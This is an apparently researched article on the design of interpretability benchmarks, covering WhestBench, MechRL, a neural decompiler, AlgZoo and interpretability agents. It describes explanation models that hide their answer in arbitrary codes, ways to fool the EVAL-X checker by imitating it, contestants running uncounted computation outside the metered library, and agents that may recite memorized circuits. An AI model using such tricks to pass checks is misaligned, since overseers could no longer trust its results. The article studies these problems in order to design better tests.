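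The decompiler was tested on 1,000 separately generated programs in two ways. In the first test, it predicted each piece of a program given the correct preceding pieces. In the second, it continued from its own output, as it would in real use.

| Result | Correct beginning supplied | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Valid code | 60% | 91% |
| Same behaviour as the original program | 41% | 73% |

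Thurnherr and Riesen report in their paper's summary that the decompiler reproduced over 30 per cent of programs exactly and over 70 per cent functionally, but these figures come from different tests. They suggest that the decompiler did better alone on the other two measures because it could stay consistent with its own earlier choices.

The true share of mechanisms recovered must lie somewhere between 26 and 73 per cent. An exact match is too strict a test, because two different programs can compile to the same weights. Matching behaviour is too lenient, because different programs can give the same outputs. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 inputs, although only about 5 per cent had identical code.

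The duplicates also raise the possibility that some test programs appear among the 533,000 training programs. The decompiler could reproduce those from memory.

Thurnherr and Riesen don't claim the method is ready for ordinary networks, whose weights are far less orderly than those of compiled networks. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Even a correct program can take a person several minutes to understand.

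### One policy for many behaviours

The predictor in *MechRL* is a policy, a small neural network that chooses which edges to cut. EAP-IG first ranks GPT-2 small's edges for the behaviour, and the policy works on the top 3,000. At each step, it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. GPT-2 then runs once to measure how much its predictions have changed. During training, the policy was rewarded for shrinking the circuit and heavily penalised if faithfulness fell below a target.

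The twelve training behaviours were four variants each of indirect object identification, completing a date with a later year, and completing Python documentation. The frozen policy then had up to sixteen attempts at each of the seven held-out behaviours. In a second version, the policy first trained briefly on each new behaviour.

The table shows the number of edges in the circuit for five of the seven, with the circuit's faithfulness in brackets. Faithfulness here compares the circuit's predictions with the model's over the whole vocabulary, and 1 means they are identical.

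| Held-out behaviour | Frozen policy | After extra training | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 628 (0.997) | 390 (0.995) | 67 (0.94) |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 (0.826) | 290 (0.920) | 108 (0.93) |
| Syllogism with opposites | 779 (0.847) | 700 (0.943) | 155 (0.92) |
| Capital of a country | 753 (0.843) | 650 (0.892) | 113 (0.72) |
| Multiple choice | 819 (0.874) | 700 (0.933) | 217 (0.94) |

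The frozen policy clearly transfers to some extent. For subject–verb agreement, one of the two behaviours not shown, its circuit contains 11 of the 12 components that researchers had identified by hand. But ACDC's circuits are much smaller, and four of the frozen policy's five circuits fall short of the 0.9 target used in the final comparison.

Extra training fixes most of these shortfalls but takes about 40,000 runs per behaviour. That raises c to about 42,500, more than twice the largest number of runs ACDC needed for any behaviour. With c that high, the predictor would never save enough runs to make up for its initial training, however many behaviours it was used on.

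A control experiment supports the claim that the policy learned something reusable. Policies trained from random weights on a single held-out behaviour for 200 rounds kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges as the pretrained policy did after 80 rounds.

However, every behaviour came from the same network, GPT-2 small. The policy's inputs include the layers that each edge connects, so it may have learned where useful edges tend to lie in that network. Only a test on a different model could show whether it learned a general method. The initial ranking also limits the method. *MechRL* leaves out induction (continuing a repeated sequence) because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges.

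### Learned corrections in WhestBench

WhestBench explicitly permits trained predictors. AIcrowd lets contestants bundle weights, lookup tables and other precomputed data with their code. The budget covers only computation during the evaluation, so the score depends on c but not on T. In Phase 2, AIcrowd restricted contestants' code more tightly but still allowed bundled data, adding that the sponsor may disqualify a submission if a bundled file is not genuinely data.

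According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, more teams tried learned corrections than any other technique. Many wanted to reduce the errors that build up in covariance propagation. The corrections worked when teams fitted them along the whole computation, so that each layer's correction accounted for the earlier ones. Corrections fitted separately at one point mostly failed on new networks. The table gives examples from the census and its August update.

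| Correction | How contestants fitted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment at every layer | Along the whole computation | About 8.4 times better than the uncorrected estimator |
| New treatment of fourth-order cumulants | Along the whole computation, on 160 networks | 77% less error than third-order cumulant propagation on 30 new networks |
| Small recurrent network that predicts the estimator's error at a middle layer | On thousands of networks, from quantities tracked through the earlier layers | 17–19% less error on held-out networks |
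| Non-linear correction of remaining errors | Locally | 3.5 times worse outside the validation data |
| Decision trees applied to the final layer | Locally | Slightly worse on networks left out of the fitting |

Local corrections fail because errors in different layers partly cancel. If one layer makes the final estimate 3 units too high and the next makes it 3 units too low, the result is correct, and repairing only the first layer makes it 3 units too low. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that this happened to one contestant, whose final answer became 8.5 times worse after they replaced an estimator's variances with the true ones. The same contestant could predict most of the error at each step (R² = 0.84), but correcting for it brought no improvement.

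A large training set did not guarantee success either. One contestant trained an estimator on 499,000 networks, and it scored 1.95 × 10⁻⁶, about three times worse than plain sampling. The contestant later discovered that deleting the learned mechanism at the centre of the design, which accounted for 61 per cent of the computation, changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure.

By contrast, multiplying a simple formula's estimates by a single constant, about 0.992, cuts their error to about a third. jamesrahenry, who also wrote the census, describes this constant. Two teams found nearly the same value independently, but nobody has been able to derive it. The constant is the same for every Phase 1 network, so it contains no information about any particular one, but it may reflect a real mathematical property of random networks of this size.

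### Hiding the answer in an explanation

A predictor that outputs explanations instead of numbers creates another problem. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) studies methods that explain a classification by picking out the important parts of the input, such as a few words or pixels. To avoid a slow analysis of each input, these methods train two models together: a selector that chooses features from the whole input, and a classifier that labels the input from those features alone. If the classifier succeeds, the selector has supposedly found the important features.

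But the selector can classify the input itself and encode the answer in what it selects. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the selector classifies a film review as positive or negative, then selects a full stop if it is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor learns this code during training and classifies the reviews as accurately as the selector does, even though the explanation is a punctuation mark that has nothing to do with the review's opinion.

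Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes can be the best strategy. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes each additional feature, then the optimal selector never picks more than one feature. They also prove that selectors can omit a feature that decides which other features matter. For example, a blood test might determine whether a doctor should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The selector can use the blood test to choose the right image and show only that image, so the test never appears in the explanation.

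Their check, EVAL-X, uses an evaluator that has never seen the code:

1. Take the training inputs and hide each feature with a probability of 50 per cent.
2. Train an evaluator to predict the class from whatever remains visible.
3. Freeze it, and give it only the features that the selector chose.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor.

In the film example, most positive and negative reviews contain both full stops and commas. The evaluator therefore learns that neither mark helps much in predicting the class, and its accuracy falls to about 50 per cent.

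The effect was just as clear on images of handwritten digits. L2X and INVASE train the selector and predictor together. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid the problem, instead trains its predictor on inputs with randomly hidden features.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, selecting one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
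| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would score about 10 per cent, so L2X's single pixel gave the evaluator almost no information. The evaluator was trained on almost no images with only one visible pixel, which may have lowered its score, but one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit reliably.

EVAL-X detects arbitrary codes but not all empty explanations. Hsia and colleagues built a selector that is given only a film review and its predicted class, and picks the words in the review that are most typical of that class. If the prediction is "positive", it might pick "great" and "moving", whether or not the classifier used them. With ten words, the evaluator's accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier itself, a drop too small for the check to flag.

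*Don't be fooled* (2023) identifies a related weakness in methods that explain a single class. If a review is evenly mixed and the method shows only the positive words, a reader will be more confident that the review is positive than the full text warrants. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* defines encoding more generally, in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the answer if knowing which features were chosen helps predict the class beyond what the values of those features already reveal.

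These studies concern features of inputs, but a model trained to explain networks could do the same thing. Suppose the task is to determine whether a network contains a hidden rule. An explainer could highlight head 1 if the answer is yes and head 2 if it is no, and a reader trained with it would learn to infer the answer from which head is highlighted. Benchmarks that require one circuit for a whole task are safer because the same circuit has to produce different answers on different inputs.

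### Arguments for and against permission

Several sources defend learning from earlier cases. *MechRL* points out that ACDC's work on one circuit doesn't help it find the next. Jethani and colleagues exposed a flaw in trained explainers but still favour them because they need only one pass per input. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* defends adding fitted coefficients to a mechanistic estimator by comparing it to physics, where researchers sometimes absorb complex processes into a few coefficients.

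If the score leaves out training compute, it measures the compute needed for each further use, which is what matters to someone who has to check hundreds of versions of a model. A ban would also be hard to define. The evenly spread directions that many WhestBench contestants used are a precomputed table. A formula derived by studying random networks is also prior knowledge, and it's not obvious why a fitted constant should be treated differently.

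ARC, however, says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants or on opaque code optimized by language models. It is also unsure whether strong entries written mainly by language models will yield general insights. The hidden codes that Jethani and colleagues found are another reason for caution, at least where contestants submit explanations.

Another objection is that a trained predictor can improve its score by using what the test networks have in common, without revealing how any one of them works. This is possible in WhestBench because the test networks in each phase share one size and one weight distribution, and the constant 0.992 improves the score in this way. Other benchmarks have even simpler regularities. In AgenticInterpBench, for example, a trained predictor would soon learn to guess the most common component label.

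### Rules between permission and prohibition

Counting the computation used in training would prevent contestants from gaining an advantage through unlimited preparation. Suppose calculating the answer for each of the 499,000 training networks took as much computation as WhestBench allows for one test network. Spread over 100 test networks, this alone would add almost 5,000 times the budget to each. But the result depends heavily on N, as the comparison with ACDC shows, and a small test set would make almost any trained method look wasteful. Reporting T and c separately would be more informative, because readers could then work out the total for the number of cases they expect to have. When several teams use the same public training data, as happened in Phase 1, it is also unclear whose total should include the computation used to produce it.

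A cap on stored data can limit memorization, but the 8 GB memory limit that AIcrowd introduced for Phase 2 is far too high to have much effect. The recurrent network in the table of corrections has about 52,000 parameters, which take up roughly 0.2 MB, and the constant 0.992 takes up a few bytes. A much stricter cap would rule out large tables of solved cases, but no cap could distinguish a short formula that reflects a mechanism from one that merely fits the data.

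Testing a predictor on held-out networks and tasks is a better test of what it has learned, but how much the result shows depends on how different the new cases are. The decompiler was tested on new programs of the same kind, and the policy in *MechRL* was tested on new behaviours in the same network. WhestBench's final run on new networks protects against overfitting to the public ones but not against learning regularities that all such networks share. Phase 2 used a new network size, so contestants had to check whether their old constants still worked, but AIcrowd announced the size and published example networks, which gave them time to fit new constants. To test whether a method generalizes across architectures, the organisers would have to keep the size secret until the evaluation.

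When contestants submit explanations, a benchmark can also fix the reader, meaning the person, model or program that uses the explanation to make a prediction. If contestants can't train the reader, it can't learn a code from them. The reader should also be secret. Hsia and colleagues show that someone with access to the EVAL-X evaluator can search each review for a single word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer. Someone without access could still train four imitations of the evaluator and choose words by majority vote. With 50 words or more, this escaped detection.

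A fixed predictor can still score well without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small model to read a description of a feature and predict which words in a text activate it. It scored 0.526 on features it had not seen in training. An identical model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83 per cent as much, partly because the active word tended to be near the middle of the stored texts. On ordinary passages, the score of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

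The same control would be useful for predictors that read weights. Organisers could train a copy of the predictor with the weights withheld or shuffled between networks, and report how much of the original score remains. A predictor that has learned only general regularities would score almost as well under this control.

Programs are the easiest explanations to check, because a computer can interpret them. Anyone can run the decompiler's output, or compile it with Tracr, and compare the result with the original network. The decompiler's method and training time then matter much less. This kind of check doesn't help with WhestBench, however, because contestants submit only numbers.

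Besides rewarding the best scores, ARC offers a prize, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for the algorithm that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC looks for new mechanistic ideas that made a large difference to the results. Contestants can submit a technical report tied to one graded entry, and must say how much they relied on language models and which of their explanations are guesses.

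This arrangement seems to have encouraged work that could not have won on score. Team Puffi submitted two Phase 1 entries, one for each kind of prize. The mechanistic entry, which used the new treatment of fourth-order cumulants, scored about 18 times worse than the other, which relied mainly on sampling. If the only prize had been for the best score, the team would have had little reason to submit the mechanistic entry. The drawback is that ARC has to read the reports and decide which ideas count as mechanistic, so the mechanistic prize depends on human judgement that an automatic score avoids.

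## Should fresh reasoning about each network be allowed?

A contestant can also skip prior training and work only on the network under test. Methods such as ACDC do this, but they follow the same steps each time, so anyone can run them on a new network. A person or an AI agent instead chooses each step after seeing the last result, and may end up with a method that suits only that network.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a program that uses a fixed procedure to convert a recurrent network into a finite state machine and then into Python code. Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time and update a set of internal numbers at each step. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not.

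An open-ended investigation can reach conclusions that such a procedure cannot express. In 2023 Stephen Casper published two trained networks and challenged readers to find the function that had labelled each one's training data. The second was a small transformer that sorts pairs of numbers into two classes. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explains how it does this, but argues that the network never learned the original function, so nobody could recover that function from its weights. Casper accepted this as a solution, with some reservations, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. A program that always outputs a labelling function could not have given this answer.

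### What full understanding means

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) gives some idea of how far people can get on one network when they have plenty of time. It describes ARC's attempts to understand some very small networks. AlgZoo is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

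For ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its accuracy from its weights. One test compares the estimate with sampling, as in WhestBench. The other, surprise accounting, is stricter and adds up, in bits, how unlikely each coincidence is that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. A check with an even chance of succeeding adds 1 bit, and a check with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. ARC claims full understanding only if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Roughly, training supplies 40 bits if only one in 2⁴⁰ random choices of weights would do as well.

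The smallest network that Hilton discusses has two neurons and ten parameters, and it reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, whose neurons end up holding

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

On the input (3, 5), these are 2 and 0. Only one of them can be above zero, and the output layer uses it to identify the smaller number. The trained network does nearly the same, but it sometimes weights the two numbers slightly unequally, so it makes a mistake on about 1 input in 13,000, where the two are almost equal.

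To derive that error rate, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions in which the difference between the network's two logits is a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four of the regions, the answer is right as long as a particular one of the two weights is larger. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they agree to within 1 part in 2,048. The bill for this explanation is

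- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for checking which weight is larger in four regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits. ARC finds it plausible that training had to supply about that many bits, mainly to make the weights nearly equal, so it considers the network fully understood.

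### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical. Each neuron is either on or off after each number, so a network with d neurons that reads n numbers has up to 2^(d × n) activity patterns, although many never occur.

| Neurons | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | Possible patterns | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 16 | Full |
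| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 4,096 | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | about 10⁴⁸ | Partial |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of separate checks. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which differ in the symmetries they use and the computation they need. To test the method, they added random noise to the weights many times and compared its estimates with the noisy networks' true accuracy. The method was roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers are less certain that they fully understand this network than the smaller one, but they learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

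At 432 parameters, the researchers at the Alignment Research Center had to look for meaningful quantities in the neurons instead. They found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far (or 0, if every number is negative). At each step, their new values are approximately

neuron 2 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4)

neuron 4 = ReLU(new number − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4)

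On the sequence 3, 5, 4, this gives:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. Neurons 1 and 6 each leave out one recent number, take the maximum of the rest and subtract the newest number. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. For example, leaving out each of 4, 9 and 7 in turn gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but it needed 22 neurons, compared with 16 in the trained network.

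Three things stopped the researchers there. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so no small group can be studied alone. The researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their own version. And each description was only approximate, and the errors grew as the researchers moved on to more complicated neurons. So they could say what several neurons compute but not derive the figure of 95.3 per cent. ARC says even matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

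Readers attempted the challenge in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*. One fitted the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fitted well (R² = 0.992) but left most of the network unexplained. Another reader, Keane, found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, and described how the network's final state encodes a position as an angle on a spiral. Someone then replied asking for an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. Keane then worked out which neurons are active after each large input, which reduces the remaining steps to a single linear map, but was unsure whether this met the request. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full solution, with or without AI help.

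### Can an agent reproduce published explanations?

Most tests of interpretability agents set an easier standard than ARC's: whether the agent describes a component as a human expert would. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent circuits that researchers had already found and asked it what each component does. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. For each component, it received 20 prompts and some initial measurements, and then repeated three steps:

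1. Analyse the results so far.
2. Propose three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose experiments to test these hypotheses, and write new prompts if necessary.

The agent, Claude, could look at which tokens a head attends to, patch a component's activation, or use the "logit lens", which converts a component's output directly into scores for the next token. To test whether a head in the IOI circuit responds only to people, for example, it wrote a sentence about a company sending a proposal to its client. Once it had settled on a description for every component, it grouped the components by role.

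The six test circuits came from published studies:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Completing a date with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

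GPT-5, acting as the judge, read each of the agent's descriptions and picked the published description that matched best. Agreement was fairly high but rarely perfect. The judge always had to pick one, so tasks with fewer options are less demanding. A random pick would be right half the time on dates, which has only two groups, but only one time in seven on IOI in Pythia.

Letting the agent run its own experiments brought no consistent gain. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. A simpler system gave Claude a fixed set of results for each component and had it write a description in one step. These descriptions agreed with the published explanations about as often as the agent's did.

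An agent that disagrees with an expert may be right. One published analysis labels head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that copied the published label would have scored higher than one that reported its own results.

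### Memory and guesswork

An agent may also have memorized the published answer. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, like GPT-5, could recite the IOI circuit without seeing any experimental results. This memorization was hard to detect in the agent's normal work because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its answers still contained mistakes.

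Some mechanisms are easy to guess even if the circuit is kept out of the training data. Claude showed no sign of having memorized the circuit for recalling what is in each box, but it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Anyone who reads a few of the prompts can see that the model has to find the right box and then fetch its contents.

To check whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. They shuffled the numbers from each tool and blended them with the real ones:

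result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's score fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. The score should hardly depend on α if Claude were only reciting, so the experiments clearly influenced its answers. Below 0.7, the score barely changed, either because enough of the real pattern was still visible or because Claude filled the gaps from memory. The test also can't rule out that memory helped when the results were clean, because Claude may partly remember an answer but abandon it when the evidence flatly contradicts it.

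### Swapping heads with the same role

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the network. They exchanged the weights that decide where a head attends (its query and key weights), then separately those that decide what it writes to the residual stream (its value and output weights). The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two exchanges:

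distance = ½ × (change after the first exchange + change after the second)

The change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the network's predictions before and after, which is 0 if they are identical. A silhouette score then measures how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. Let a be a head's average distance to the rest of its own group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

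(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average score over all heads in a circuit, with the best of several runs in brackets.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
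| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, and on the acronyms task their best runs also beat the published groups. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups, except on IOI in Pythia, where the rank correlation was only 0.03.

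However, the published groups score no higher than 0.21. Either the experts grouped the heads poorly, or the distance only roughly measures whether heads have the same role. The distance may be at fault for two reasons. Two heads in different layers might copy names from differently encoded inputs, so exchanging their weights would break both even though the same description fits them. Two heads that hardly matter would also seem interchangeable whatever they do. The test also ignores the descriptions, so a correct grouping with entirely wrong explanations would get full marks. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. It may be most useful for choosing the best of several runs without an answer key.

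### Agents on networks with a known program

Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of memorization by building AgenticInterpBench from the InterpBench networks. They left out the two IOI networks, since language models know that circuit well. Some risk remains because the networks' programs are public and the network that counts the letter x is based on the main example in *Tracr*.

The HyVE agent handles one component at a time. It plans observations and writes the code to make them, states a hypothesis, then designs and runs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. It receives the benchmark's five role labels only after it has finished with all the components, so it can't base its hypotheses on them.

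Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. For the table, two AI judges graded each description, and the lower grade counted. Human raters scored how sound the validation plans were for a sample of 17 components.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
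| Correct description of the network's task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. For the network that counts the letter x, one sound plan was to swap the MLP's activations between an x and another letter, with the prediction that the output would change as if the letters themselves had been swapped. For a network that flags spam keywords, one hypothesis was that the MLP combined information from earlier words. The plan was only to disable a neuron and see whether performance fell, which would not show whether the MLP combined anything.

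GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Common errors were mismatched array sizes, incorrect use of the software library and miscounted token positions. HyVE allows only five attempts to run code at each stage, so these mistakes left GPT-5.4 with more unresolved hypotheses than Claude or Gemini. Khan and colleagues published these results in June 2026. Newer models write better code, so this weakness may already matter less.

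The scores barely reflect whether an agent did any testing. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage and kept the first hypothesis, Claude's share of correct role labels fell only from 79 to 73 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 74 to 70. They also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with the same model but no prescribed procedure. It described the networks' tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but intervened on only 15 of the networks. It relied on observation alone for another 12, and for the remaining 4 it worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network.

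A good score on small networks also doesn't guarantee success on a language model. Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but it correctly explained only one of the ten components in the Llama-3-8B addition circuit, while Claude explained eight and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini often mistook a component whose activity merely reflected the answer for one that helped cause it.

### Language models before and during scoring

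WhestBench excludes fresh reasoning about each test network, but ARC encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like when writing their programs. It doesn't require anyone to understand the resulting code. ARC held the contest partly to learn how far language models can improve an algorithm when they have a clear score to aim for.

According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, submissions are scored on ordinary processors in an isolated environment without network access, so they can't call a language model elsewhere. Contestants could in principle bundle a small language model with their code, but the computation budget is too small for it to be useful. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Even the Phase 2 budget of 2.2 × 10¹² operations would allow a model with a billion parameters to process only about 1,100 tokens,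 with nothing left for the estimate itself.

The timing of the reasoning determines what a score is evidence for. A language model that helps write a WhestBench entry reasons about random networks in general, before it sees the test networks, and produces a program that others can run and study. A good WhestBench score is therefore evidence for that program. An agent like HyVE reasons about one network after seeing it and produces an explanation of that network, so a good score is evidence for the whole agent, including its language model and tools.

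### The case for and against

The best argument for allowing fresh reasoning is that networks differ. ARC needed a different approach for each of its three networks, even though all of them find the second-largest number. A rule requiring one fixed method from the start would have excluded the work that revealed how neurons 2 and 4 work together. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more broadly that researchers should study a network's neurons and circuits directly, with agents running experiments on a large scale, instead of first training a second model to untangle them.

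Open-ended work can also reveal possible problems with the expected answer. The solvers of Casper's second challenge found that the network had not learned the expected function, and Haklay and colleagues' agent raised doubts about a published label.

The most obvious objection to fresh reasoning is the number of tool calls it requires. At 14 calls per component, one pass over the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small would take about 2,200 calls, and one over the largest of Li and Subramani's neuron-level graphs would take about 5 million. Results also vary from run to run. On acronyms, the agent's groupings had an average silhouette score of −0.02 but a best score of 0.30, so a single run is weak evidence of how well the system performs.

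Another objection is that fresh reasoning about each network may produce nothing reusable. ARC regards its analysis of the AlgZoo networks as a warm-up and wants an algorithm that finds explanations without human help. Its executive director argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that people could explain the phenomena they discovered by hand, but gradient descent now finds behaviour far too complex for this, so a similar automatic search will have to find the explanations. The essay gives such a search less than a 50 per cent chance of being practical, which is a reason not to give up on agents yet.

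These objections suggest ranking agents and fixed algorithms separately, since a single ranking would compare an investigator's skill with a method's quality. They don't justify banning fresh reasoning about each network.

### Rules for time, secrecy and records

A time limit works for people but not for agents, because a contestant with more computers can run more agents at once. A token limit avoids this, although a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model. Limits also affect which skills matter. GPT-5.4 might have overtaken Claude if HyVE had allowed 20 attempts to run each piece of code instead of 5. Organisers could publish results at several budgets, as MIB does for several circuit sizes, to show whether an agent is poor at the task or just slow.

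New networks are the best protection against memorization, and small ones take little compute to train. The Bau Lab publishes a small network each month, except during the summer break, in its *Mech Interp Puzzles* series and invites readers to work out the network's algorithm. One of these networks counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. A benchmark could do the same but keep the networks secret until the test.

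Even if the task is kept secret, a few examples may be enough to guess it. One control is to give the same language model the examples without the network and subtract that score from its score with the network. A stronger control would be to train two networks that compute the same function with different algorithms, such as the two for exclusive-or that Méloux and colleagues compared, and ask which network uses which. The examples would be identical for both networks, so the language model could find the answer only by investigating the networks.

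Repeated runs deal with the variation between results if the rules specify how to combine them. Haklay and colleagues analysed each component three times, sorted each analysis into groups five times, and reported averages over all 15 results. Allowing contestants to submit their best run would reward whoever could make the most attempts. It would be fairer to let an agent choose among its own runs without seeing the answer key, for example by using the swapping test, and to count every run towards its budget.

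A benchmark could also require a record of every experiment, including failed ones, as Khan and colleagues recommend for human review. The organisers could then rerun the code and reject explanations not based on any intervention, which would have affected 16 of Claude Code's 31 answers. Judging whether an experiment really tests a hypothesis is harder to automate. Khan and colleagues used human raters for this, and only for 17 components.

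ARC's challenge on the 432-parameter network suggests a way to allow unlimited study of a network and still obtain a method. Participants have to submit a procedure for estimating accuracy, which ARC proposes to test on copies of the network with random noise added to their weights. A procedure that always gives the original network's accuracy, 95.3 per cent, would fail because each copy has a different accuracy. A procedure that relies on neurons 2 and 4 tracking the maximum could still pass, since they continue to do so under moderate noise. It would probably fail on the five other networks of the same design that ARC trained from different random starting points, where other neurons may track the maximum. ARC considers averaging over networks trained from different starting points a better test, though it takes more resources.

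## How can a benchmark prevent overfitting and uncounted computation?

ARC and AIcrowd designed WhestBench to reward better estimation algorithms. In Phase 1, contestants could also improve their scores by finding arithmetic that the compute budget did not fully count, or by tuning their programs to the 50 networks used to score the public leaderboard. AIcrowd changed the rules several times to deal with both problems.

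### Counting operations

Contestants write their programs in Python with flopscope, a library that AIcrowd modeled on NumPy, the standard package for numerical work. Each flopscope call adds a set number of operations to a running total. The total is the same on any machine, so faster hardware gives no advantage.

A program also needs some ordinary Python to run loops and arrange data, which flopscope can't count. In Phase 1, AIcrowd charged for this part by the time it took. Contestants could run other numerical libraries or their own compiled code on the same terms. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* gives the total charge as

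C = F + λR

where F is the number of counted operations, R is the number of seconds spent outside flopscope, and λ is 10¹¹ operations per second. One second outside flopscope therefore used up 37 per cent of the Phase 1 budget. AIcrowd intended this rate to be unfavourable, so that contestants would have no reason to do their arithmetic elsewhere.

The rate was too low because it roughly matched the speed of one processor core, while contestants' code had access to 16 virtual processors. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026), some contestants used these processors to run efficient sampling programs outside flopscope, so much of their computation was not counted. AIcrowd checked a random subset of submissions and found that the vast majority did not do this.

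Undercharged arithmetic has a large effect on the score. As long as plain sampling uses at least a tenth of the budget B, its expected score depends on the charge per run, c, but not on the number of runs, N. If the network's output has variance v, then

score = (v/N) × (Nc/B) = vc/B

Halving the charge per run therefore halves the score, whether the contestant has found a better algorithm or a flaw in the pricing.

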